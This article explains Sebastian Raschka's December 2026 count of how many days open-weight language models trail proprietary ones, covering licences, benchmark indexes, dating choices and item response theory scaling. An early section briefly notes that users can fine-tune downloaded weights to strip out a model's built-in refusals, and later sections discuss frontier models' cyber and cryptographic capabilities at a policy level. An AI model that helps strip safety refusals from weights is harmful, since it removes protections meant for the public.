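# How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail the Frontier: Sebastian Raschka's Measurement in Days

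## Open-weight models and the question Raschka asked

On 3 December 2026, the best language model that anyone could download was 93 days behind the models that companies offer only as a service, and the best downloadable American model was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated both figures by finding the day a service-only model first reached the same score.

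A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Its abilities are stored in a long list of numbers called parameters or weights, which start as random values. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its guess at each next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the guess. In further rounds of training, people or other programs grade the model's answers, which turns the predictor into an assistant that can hold a conversation or write software. When training ends, the numbers stop changing and the company has the finished model as a set of files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is named for its 405 billion weights.

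Anyone can download the leading open-weight models and, with enough hardware, run them without help from the companies that trained them, but not everyone has the hardware to run the largest ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, surveyed the field in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In that survey, the best model that runs on one server scores ten index points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three below.

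### Open-weight, open-source and proprietary

A proprietary (or "closed") model stays on its maker's machines, and customers exchange text with it through an app or a programming interface. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defined an open-source model for a Harvard class in October as one that also comes with its training data and code, so that other people can replicate it.

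Lambert, who helped build one such family, the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2, treats openness as a spectrum. The chipmaker NVIDIA is somewhere in the middle, since it releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Everyday usage is looser, and people often call any downloadable model "open source". Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and used "open source" in the title of its report, with a note inside that "open" means downloadable weights unless stated otherwise. It found that none of the sixteen came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, asks for. If Raschka had counted only models that meet the strict definition, he would have found very few near the top.

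Once a model is released, researchers who have its weights can measure how its internal signals respond to different prompts and repeat a test as often as they like on a copy they know has not changed. They cannot tell from the weights what text the model was trained on, and need the training data for that. Outsiders who study a proprietary model see only its answers and whatever else the company publishes.

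Anyone who has the weights can also change them by training the model further on their own data. Businesses use this technique, called fine-tuning, to adapt a general model to tasks such as insurance claims or legal drafting. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the refusals that its maker built in. Some makers of proprietary models sell fine-tuning too, but they keep the resulting model on their own machines and can reject a fine-tuning request.

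Proprietary, open-weight and open-source models differ most in how far their makers can withdraw them. The maker of a proprietary model can switch it off, replace it with a safer version or close one customer's account, and the change applies to everyone it concerns. The maker of an open-weight model can delete the download page, but every copy people have already made keeps working. An open-source release is just as final, and it also gives others the means to build the model again.

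The maker of an open-weight model can still set terms for its use through a licence. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the large Chinese developers, have used standard permissive licences that let people use, modify and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. Other developers attach more conditions. Lambert says companies that sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. He also says Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, which Google dropped when it moved Gemma 4 to a standard licence. It is hard to see how Google could have used that right to restrict a copy on an offline computer. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence can restrain a company with a legal department and something to lose, but it probably does little to stop a criminal.

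### Benchmarks and the frontier

Testers usually judge whether one model is behind another by giving many models the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. GSM8K, an early benchmark, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Terminal-Bench has a model carry out jobs by typing commands into a computer. GDPval-AA uses tasks from professional office work, and in Frontend Code Arena developers vote on web pages without knowing which model built them. Some benchmark scores are the share of correct answers, while others are ratings that depend on which other models took part.

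RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that follows software developers, calls a benchmark "saturated" once all or most models have effectively solved it, because it then no longer separates good models from better ones. GSM8K is now saturated. RedMonk still included saturated tests in its comparison because they show how open models caught up in earlier years. Tracking progress from 2024 to 2026 on a single benchmark is difficult, because a test hard enough to rank models in 2024 may be far too easy now, and a test that ranks the present leaders might have given the older models scores close to zero. Testers get round this by combining many benchmarks into an index. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which was built for comparison over time.

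"The frontier" loosely means the best current AI models, but a measurement in days needs a more precise definition. Here it means the public frontier, which is the best score that any publicly available proprietary model has reached by a given date. It rises only on the day a company releases a model with a higher score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held it on 3 December. Companies test models for weeks or months before selling them, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

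### Who makes which

Three American companies make the best-known proprietary models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. They include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, whose models share its name. The model that was 93 days behind is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026.

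In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, the entries for 2023 belong to Meta, which published the first LLaMA that February, and to the French company Mistral. The timeline stops in August 2026, and all four of that year's entries belong to Z.ai and Moonshot. Meta still publishes weights, now under the name Muse. Amazon, a late American entrant, released the weights of Ergo, the model that was 177 days behind, on 1 December, two days before Raschka published.

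Some companies make both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Google has its Gemma line alongside Gemini. But the leading American companies have so far not released the weights of their best models.

Many people use open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's data leaves out everyone who buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of overall market share.

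### The post of 3 December

Sebastian Raschka is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate who writes mainly for people who want to understand how language models work and build them. He publishes a newsletter, *Ahead of AI*, books and courses on coding language models and reasoning models from scratch, and an online gallery of the internal designs of published models. The gallery follows open-weight releases one by one, which is reasonable preparation for a count like this one. The post is a chart with a few paragraphs around it, and it begins with the news: "With today's cryptography announcements, I got curious".

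Raschka did not name the announcements, but the candidates are clear. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the attack against the standards themselves would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery separate from Anthropic's, Martin reported in *UK cyber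 agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said the same day that it was confident in the post-quantum standards, but this was about seven hours after the post.

If a frontier model can find weaknesses in encryption, the next question is how long it will be before a model that anyone can download can do the same. In their joint statement, the NSA and its partners wrote of preparing for the "inevitable widespread use" of such capabilities, including by cybercriminals and hostile states.

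The count in days does not quite answer that question. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic produced its results with unreleased Claude models. Nobody outside the company can use those models, so they are not part of the public frontier. The 93-day count starts when a proprietary model goes on sale, so it may not have started yet for the models behind that week's headlines.

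### Who needs the number

Buyers want to know what they give up by choosing a model they can run themselves. In September Mozilla put the best open model three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, which may be a good bargain for a company that can wait a few months for a given level of ability. But capability is only part of the decision. Among 1,411 people in Mozilla's developer survey, 17% named weak model performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure. Open models also reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, and Mozilla blames this on tooling, which a shorter lag would not fix.

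Governments can press a company to restrict a proprietary model after its release, but they cannot recall published weights, so any rule about open-weight models has to apply before release. The lag roughly indicates how long a restriction on the leading proprietary models would keep an ability scarce. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about frontier AI in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026): "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to withhold them.

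The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. While an ability exists only in proprietary models, the makers can watch for misuse and give defenders early access. Once it exists in a downloadable model, attackers can use it in private. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the gap, puts the delay for cyber skills at six to seven months, longer than the 93 days for general ability. Delay gives only partial protection to encrypted information, because messages intercepted now can be stored until open models catch up. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means.

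## How Raschka counts the lag and what the count shows

Raschka's chart plots Progress Index scores against time, with a stepped line showing the public frontier. Each open-weight model is a dot marking its score and the day its weights became public. A horizontal line runs back from the dot to the stepped line, and its length in days is the model's lag.

### The calculation

Anyone with a list of scores and release dates can get the same number without the chart:

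1. Look up the open-weight model's score.
2. List the proprietary models that score at least as high, leaving out any that the public could not use.
3. Find the one that came out first and note the date.
4. Count the days from that date to the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

The result is the lag at release. The current lag runs up to today instead and is based on whichever open-weight model has the best score now.

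In symbols, let F(t) be the public frontier on day t, and let t∗(s) be the day the frontier first reached a score of s:

F(t) = the highest score of any proprietary model released to the public on or before day t

t∗(s) = the first day t on which F(t) ≥ s

If a model with score s had its weights published on day w, and today is day T, then:

lag at release = w − t∗(s)

current lag = T − t∗(s), where s is the best open-weight score today

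F never falls, because a record still stands after a company withdraws the model that set it. Setting s to the best score among American open-weight models gives the current lag of the best American model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first proprietary model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which became generally available on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). So t∗(337) is 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. Another 29 days had passed by 3 December, bringing the current lag to 93 days.

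Amazon's Ergo scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 reached first, on 9 June. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, 175 days later. Raschka wrote his post two days after that, when the count was 177 days.

### How the two lags behave

The lag at release is fixed once the weights are out. The current lag grows by a day every day, then drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July release, was level with a proprietary model from 23 April. If no other open-weight model had beaten it before Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, the current lag would have been 194 days on 3 November and 64 days on 4 November. The real drop was probably smaller, because in late October two other models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, led the released open-weight models on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm that publishes the Progress Index. One of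 them may well have overtaken Kimi K3 on the Progress Index too. Even so, the current lag depends heavily on how recently somebody released a good open-weight model, and Raschka took his reading a month after one.

The two lags are easy to confuse. The day after the post, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had taken 93 days to reach the proprietary model's level, but it had taken 64. The other 29 days passed after Kimi had caught up with Fable 5.1, so the same mistake a week later would have given 100 days.

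A new proprietary model has no effect on either lag. On 3 December the best proprietary score was 368, from Claude Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 had scored 400, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, because Fable 5.1 had already reached 337 on 1 September. The lag measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. A buyer who wants to know how much better the newest proprietary model is needs the score gap instead, which was 31 points for Kimi and 45 for Ergo.

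Points don't convert into days at a fixed rate. The frontier passed 323 on 9 June and 337 on 1 September, so those 14 points took 84 days, or six days a point. It then went from 337 to 368 in at most 93 days, or three days a point or less. An open-weight model 14 points behind might therefore trail by about three months at the first rate, but by six weeks or less at the second.

### Five releases

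Raschka writes that several flagship open-weight releases were "roughly 2 to 6 months behind at launch". The text of his post gives the lag at release for five models. For two of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, he also names the proprietary model that reached the same score first. For the other three, readers can subtract the lag from the date the weights came out to find the day the frontier reached that score, then check which company released something that day.

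| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Date of the proprietary match | Proprietary match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (reconstructed) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (reconstructed) |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (reconstructed) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (named in the post) |
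| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (named in the post) |

All three reconstructed matches are OpenAI models, and in each case the count lands exactly on the launch date. GPT-4o was OpenAI's new general-purpose model in May 2024, the month Raschka's chart begins. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Major launches were months apart in 2024, so the count is unlikely to have landed on two of them by chance.

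The match for Kimi K3 is less certain. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the release of the weights on 27 July. That was 95 days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April. But by spring 2026 the companies were releasing models every few weeks, so a matching date is weaker evidence than it would have been two years earlier. The 95-day lag is Raschka's own figure and does not depend on the match being right.

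Unlike the other four models, Ergo was not the best open-weight model when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored 14 points higher. Raschka included Ergo because it is the best American open-weight model, which is a good reason, but its 175-day lag measures how far American open-weight models trail the frontier, not how far the best open-weight models do. Without Ergo, the lags in the table run from 64 to 130 days, or about two to four months, so the upper end of "2 to 6 months" comes entirely from Ergo.

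### The 84 days between the Chinese and American leaders

Raschka subtracts Kimi's current lag from Ergo's and concludes that the Chinese and American leaders are "about 3 months apart by this measure". The qualification "by this measure" matters because both counts end on 3 December and differ only in their starting dates, the launches of Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The difference is therefore the 84 days Anthropic took to get from one score to the other.

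Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December, so Kimi reached Ergo's level 27 days before Ergo did, not three months.

Another Chinese model might have reached 323 before Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would make the Chinese lead longer than 27 days. Kimi K3 could not have, because it was level with a proprietary model from April and no proprietary model reached 323 until June. GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are candidates. Settling the question would require running Raschka's procedure with Chinese open-weight models in place of the proprietary ones to find the first day on which any of them scored 323.

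No American open-weight developer had reached Kimi's 337 by 3 December, so nobody can yet say how long it will take them. It might take much less than 84 days or much more.

### Choosing the dates

Moonshot AI let people use Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available that day through the company's apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded trying the model on the day it appeared, 23 October. That was 52 days after Fable 5.1, so counting to the first day of public access would shorten the lag at release by 12 days.

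For those 12 days Kimi K3.1 Pro was in practice a proprietary model that Moonshot had promised to open. Artificial Analysis still ranked it first among open-weight models on its Intelligence Index on 27 October, with 46 points and the note "weights not yet released". The proprietary leader had 58 points, and the best models that people could download had 32. The gap that day was therefore 12 points if Kimi is counted as open-weight, and 26 if only downloadable models are counted.

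As promised, Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, by the time TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared early on 5 November. It had also released Kimi K3 in two steps, announcing the model on 16 July, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and releasing the weights 11 days later. Kimi K3's lag is 84 days if counted to the announcement and 95 if counted to the release of the weights. The choice of date doesn't change Ergo's lag, because Amazon (2026) announced the model and released its weights on the same day.

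For a measurement of open-weight models, the release date of the weights is a better choice than the earlier date when the public could first use the model. Customers who wanted to run the model on their own machines had to wait for the weights, as did anyone who wanted to remove its refusals, and until 4 November Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights. One could argue for the earlier date because Raschka dates a proprietary model from the day the public could use it. Treating open-weight models the same way would be fairer for comparing developers, and it would suit customers who are happy to send prompts to Moonshot's servers and care only about the price.

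Even that date is a little early for most people. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted, and a company needs time to download them and set up machines that can run them.

### The nineteen days without Fable 5

Ergo's lag depends on when Fable 5 became public, and a suspension soon after launch complicates that date. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June and described it as "available everywhere today". Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company restored access worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

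Fable 5 was public for three days and then unavailable for nineteen. If the count starts on 1 July, Ergo's lag at release falls from 175 days to 153 and its current lag from 177 to 155. The difference between the Chinese and American leaders falls from 84 days to 62. Kimi K3.1 Pro's figures stay the same because Fable 5.1 came out after the suspension ended.

The right start date depends on the question. By Raschka's definition, the frontier reached 323 on 9 June. Members of the public used a model of this level that day, and Anthropic could still build one after it switched the model off. A count of how long paying customers had something that American open-weight models could not offer would leave out most of June.

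Public access to Fable 5 was also incomplete on some subjects. When the model's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic gave only selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, so most customers did not get Fable 5's full ability on those subjects on either 9 June or 1 July. A single date for the whole model leaves this out, which probably matters little for office work but a good deal for hacking.

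None of these date changes shifts a lag by more than about three weeks, though time zones can add or remove another day. Whichever of these dates is used, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about two months behind at release and Ergo is at least five months behind.

### Which models get counted

Raschka counts "major" releases but does not say what makes a release major. Of the five he discusses in the text, none falls in the eighteen months between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has seven entries in that period, including Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and three versions of GLM.

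A stated rule for choosing releases would make it harder to pick ones that happen to look good or bad. One tracker, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts an open-weight model only if it beat every earlier one, so Ergo would not qualify. In the early summer of 2026, when GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model, 23 of 324 models qualified.

The tracker matches each open-weight model to the first proprietary model at the same level, much as Raschka does, but it uses the Intelligence Index. Its lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months, a much wider range than his. The longest is for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, which is also in Lambert's timeline but not among Raschka's five examples. Some of the difference must come from the index, but a reader who saw only those five examples would not guess that a well-known open-weight release might have been almost ten months behind.

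Choosing flagship releases probably makes open-weight models look better than they usually are. A developer's disappointing model is less likely to count as a flagship, and the lag at release measures each successful one when it is closest to the frontier. This works for estimating how soon a given ability can become downloadable, but the current lag is more useful to someone choosing among the open-weight models available on an ordinary day.

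### Steps in the frontier

An open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two successive frontier models. scaling01, who writes about AI progress under that name, describes three ways to measure the lag in that case. An analyst can match the open-weight model to the proprietary model just above it, which gives a shorter lag because that model came out later, or to the one just below it, which gives a longer lag. The analyst can also fit smooth curves through both sets of scores and measure the distance between the curves.

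Raschka measures each lag from the release of the next model above, so his figures are at the short end of the possible range. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The frontier was below that score on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, and at or above it on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 did. If progress inside the companies was gradual, Kimi's lag at release was between 64 and 148 days. Raschka describes Kimi as on par with Fable 5.1, which suggests that the right figure is near 64. His method would also give 64 days to a model released on the same day as Kimi that scored just above Fable 5, although that model's lag would probably be closer to 148 days.

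scaling01 prefers the fitted curves because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. But the answer then depends on the type of curve, and a smooth curve hides a sudden change in the trend. Raschka's method needs no curve, and a reader can check each of his figures with a calendar.

The lag can also change abruptly with a small change in the scores. A few more points might have put Kimi K3.1 Pro above Fable 5.1, and Raschka would then have had to match it to a newer model and report a shorter lag. This happens on a different index, the version of the Intelligence Index in use on 23 October. Willison reported that Kimi had 55 points on it, Fable 5.1 had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. With those scores, Raschka's procedure would require starting the count from Opus 5.5. He gives no error bars, so a reader cannot tell from the post how likely such a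 switch is on the Progress Index.

### When an open-weight model will reach 368

scaling01 distinguishes two questions that people often run together. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to get to where the frontier is now. All of Raschka's figures are backward-looking, and he does not estimate when an open-weight model will reach Fable 5.2's score of 368.

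The five lags in the table vary too much to forecast when an open-weight model will catch up with Fable 5.2. Moonshot took 95 days with one model and 64 with the next, and DeepSeek-R1 took 130. Adding the 64 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Fable 5.1 to the release date of Fable 5.2 assumes that open-weight developers will close the next gap as fast as the last one, which they may not do.

A forecast needs assumptions about how much computing power and talent the developers will have, and how much AI will speed up their work. In July, scaling01 made a forecast using a different index, and estimated that Chinese developers would need longer to reach the level of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview than their lag behind the frontier at the time. On Raschka's scale, the best open-weight model still had 31 points to gain on 3 December, and Ergo had 45.

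## The scale: putting models from different years on one index

The top score on the Intelligence Index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in August 2026, although models improved a good deal over that year. The blogger datamager, who noticed the fall, explains that the index is a weighted average of test scores, so totals tend to drop when Artificial Analysis replaces an easy test with a hard one.

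Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so Artificial Analysis has to keep replacing tests. Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists fifteen as "Legacy", including MMLU-Pro and MATH-500. Artificial Analysis excludes problems even from its newest tests. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, but only 40 count towards the index, because seven frontier models solved the other 30 in all five attempts at launch.

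New versions of the index come quickly. Version 4.0 dates from January 2026. GPT-5.2 led it with 51 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 three days later. Version 5 followed on 27 October.

Version 5 lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 55 to 46 but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, so adding or subtracting a constant does not convert old scores into new ones. Raschka (2026) keeps scores from the two versions on separate cards in his online gallery and notes that a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models. His chart starts in May 2024, so he needed a scale that stayed the same over the whole period.

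Two other analyses use simpler methods. yaroslavvb scores every model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, but the tests in that version suit the models of 2026, so the models of 2023 bunch together near the bottom, where their order is noisy. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, uses different tests for each period and sets the best result of the period to 100. On that measure Llama 2 70B had 39.9 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 75.7. These scores can be used to compare models within a period, but 90 points in one period and 90 in the next represent different levels of ability.

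### What Artificial Analysis has published about the Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index five weeks before Raschka used it, on the same day as version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines the Progress Index as "an item response theory estimate of general capability across Artificial Analysis evaluations".

The charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Effort controls how much work a model does before it answers. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. A lag on the Progress Index is therefore the lag between models at their strongest settings, regardless of cost, and a customer who runs Opus 5.5 at low effort may not be ahead of the best open-weight model.

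Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies identical conditions for every model. This is an advantage over collecting the scores that companies report themselves, often using different prompts and tools.

A search for the rest of the method found no list of the tests used in the estimate, no fitted difficulties and no margins of error. It also found no explanation of how Artificial Analysis set the units, or whether older models' scores change when it adds a test, though the company may have published all of this somewhere. The list of tests matters most because the company's evaluations range from command-line jobs to health conversations and multilingual questions, and a scale built mainly on one kind would favour models that are good at it.

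Epoch AI's documentation for a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), shows how such an estimate works. The Progress Index may differ in any of the details.

### Item response theory

A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory accounts for this by jointly estimating how hard the exams are and how able the students are. As datamager describes it, the SAT, an American college entrance exam, uses this method to keep scores comparable even though its questions change every year. Some questions of known difficulty appear in more than one exam, which makes it possible to put the exams on the same scale.

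In the ECI, AI models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The expected score rises towards 100% for more capable models, without reaching it, and falls towards 0% for less capable ones. The slope controls how fast the score changes with capability.

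Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of visual grid puzzles.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Climbing from 20% to 80% takes a model about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better than WeirdML does when their capability is near the benchmark's difficulty, but worse when it is far away. By the formula, models at 110 and 120 would both score below 1% on ARC-AGI, but about 6% and 12% on WeirdML.

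Epoch AI uses a computer program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. The program does not use release dates, company names or the amount of computing power that went into a model, so if later models come out as more capable, that finding comes from the scores alone.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Nobody had run the rest, and many would have been pointless because the benchmark was far too hard or too easy for the model. Models from different years can still be placed on one scale because enough models were tested on several benchmarks, including benchmarks from different periods.

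Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The current ECI is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A score near zero or near 100% shows that the model is well below or well above a test's difficulty, but not by how much.

### An example with two tests and three models

Suppose a testing firm replaces an old test with a harder one. A model from 2024 took only the old test, a model from 2026 took only the new one, and a model from 2025 took both.

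| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 73% | not run |
| 2025 | 88% | 12% |
| 2026 | not run | 50% |

On the raw scores, the 2024 model looks better than the 2026 model. To put them on one scale, assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and call the difficulty of the old test 100. Turning the formula round gives the distance between a model and a test, where p is the score:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.1

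1. The 2024 model's 73% on the old test puts it 10 points above the test's difficulty, at 110.
2. The 2025 model's 88% on the old test puts it 20 points above, at 120.
3. The 2025 model's 12% on the new test puts it 20 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test must be at 140.
4. The 2026 model's 50% on the new test puts it level with the test, also at 140.

The 2026 model is 30 points ahead of the 2024 model, although nobody ran them on the same test. The formula also predicts that the 2024 model would get about 5% on the new test and the 2026 model about 98% on the old one.

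Only the 2025 model links the new test and the 2026 model to the rest of the scale. Without it, adding 50 points to both would leave the expected scores matching the table. So would subtracting 50, which would put the 2026 model below the 2024 model. Errors in the 2025 model's scores also shift the new test and the 2026 model. If the 2025 model had by chance scored 18% on the new test instead of 12%, the new test and the 2026 model would both be placed at 135, even with the 2026 model's own result unchanged.

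In the example, four scores determine four unknown numbers exactly. Real scores contradict each other, so the program has to find a compromise while also estimating the slopes. Epoch AI therefore publishes a range for each model that has a 90% chance of containing its capability, given the scores and the method's assumptions. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty as one of the reasons for the current version.

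Some technical choices still affect the answer, including how Epoch AI handles perfect scores. The formula cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before the fit. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% would put it 46 points above. Tim H (2026) described this sensitivity in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

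An analyst who puts tests and models on one scale can also estimate when a test will stop separating the top models. datamager, who fitted such a scale to scores from Artificial Analysis, estimated in August that Terminal-Bench 2.1 would reach that point around October. Artificial Analysis moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 on 7 September.

### Setting the zero and the size of a point

In the example, the old test's difficulty of 100 is an arbitrary choice. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues point out both kinds of freedom, and say that analysts must remove them before comparing one fit with another.

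The scale was originally fixed by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes it with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. These two scores have no margin of error, and any other model's range is the uncertainty in its position relative to them. datamager puts OpenAI's o1 at 1,200.

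As a result, GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65 in the paper by Ho and colleagues, 150 on the ECI and 1,571 on datamager's index. Raschka's 337 and 368 likewise have meaning only on the Progress Index.

Scores can also change after they are published. datamager freezes its published scores, so adding a benchmark doesn't change them. Epoch AI periodically updates its data and re-estimates capabilities, which uses more evidence but can change the scores of models released years ago. If the Progress Index is re-estimated like the ECI, someone who repeats Raschka's calculation next year could get a different lag for the same model.

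### Why stretching the scale leaves the lag unchanged

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the units of such scales are deeply suspect. In Celsius, going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3, although 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. With capability, it is doubtful that even equal differences in score represent equal improvements. People care about skill at software engineering, not a score on a software test, and the relation between the two "could be almost anything". A ten-point gain might be trivial low on the scale and enormous near the top.

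The formula's S-shaped curve is a choice. A different curve could fit the same scores about as well but space the models differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* lists this issue, as "link freedom," among its caveats about this kind of measurement.

Ho and colleagues tried to interpret their units by comparing models' scores with how long people take to do the tasks those models can complete. The two were closely related (R² = 0.85), and the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 units corresponds, on the fitted relation, to tasks about 7.6 times as long. They call this interpretation fairly speculative. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and offers a chart that converts it into expected scores on particular tests. The chart is probably more useful to a buyer, though a rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI corresponds to a gain of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI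 and only 20 on WeirdML.

None of this affects a lag in days. Let g be any function that gives a larger output whenever its input is larger, so that it can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another but never changes the order of the scores. Then:

F(t) ≥ s exactly when g(F(t)) ≥ g(s)

Stretching the scores does not change the day the frontier reaches the open-weight model's score, so t∗(s) stays the same. The other date in the calculation comes from a calendar, so both lags are unchanged.

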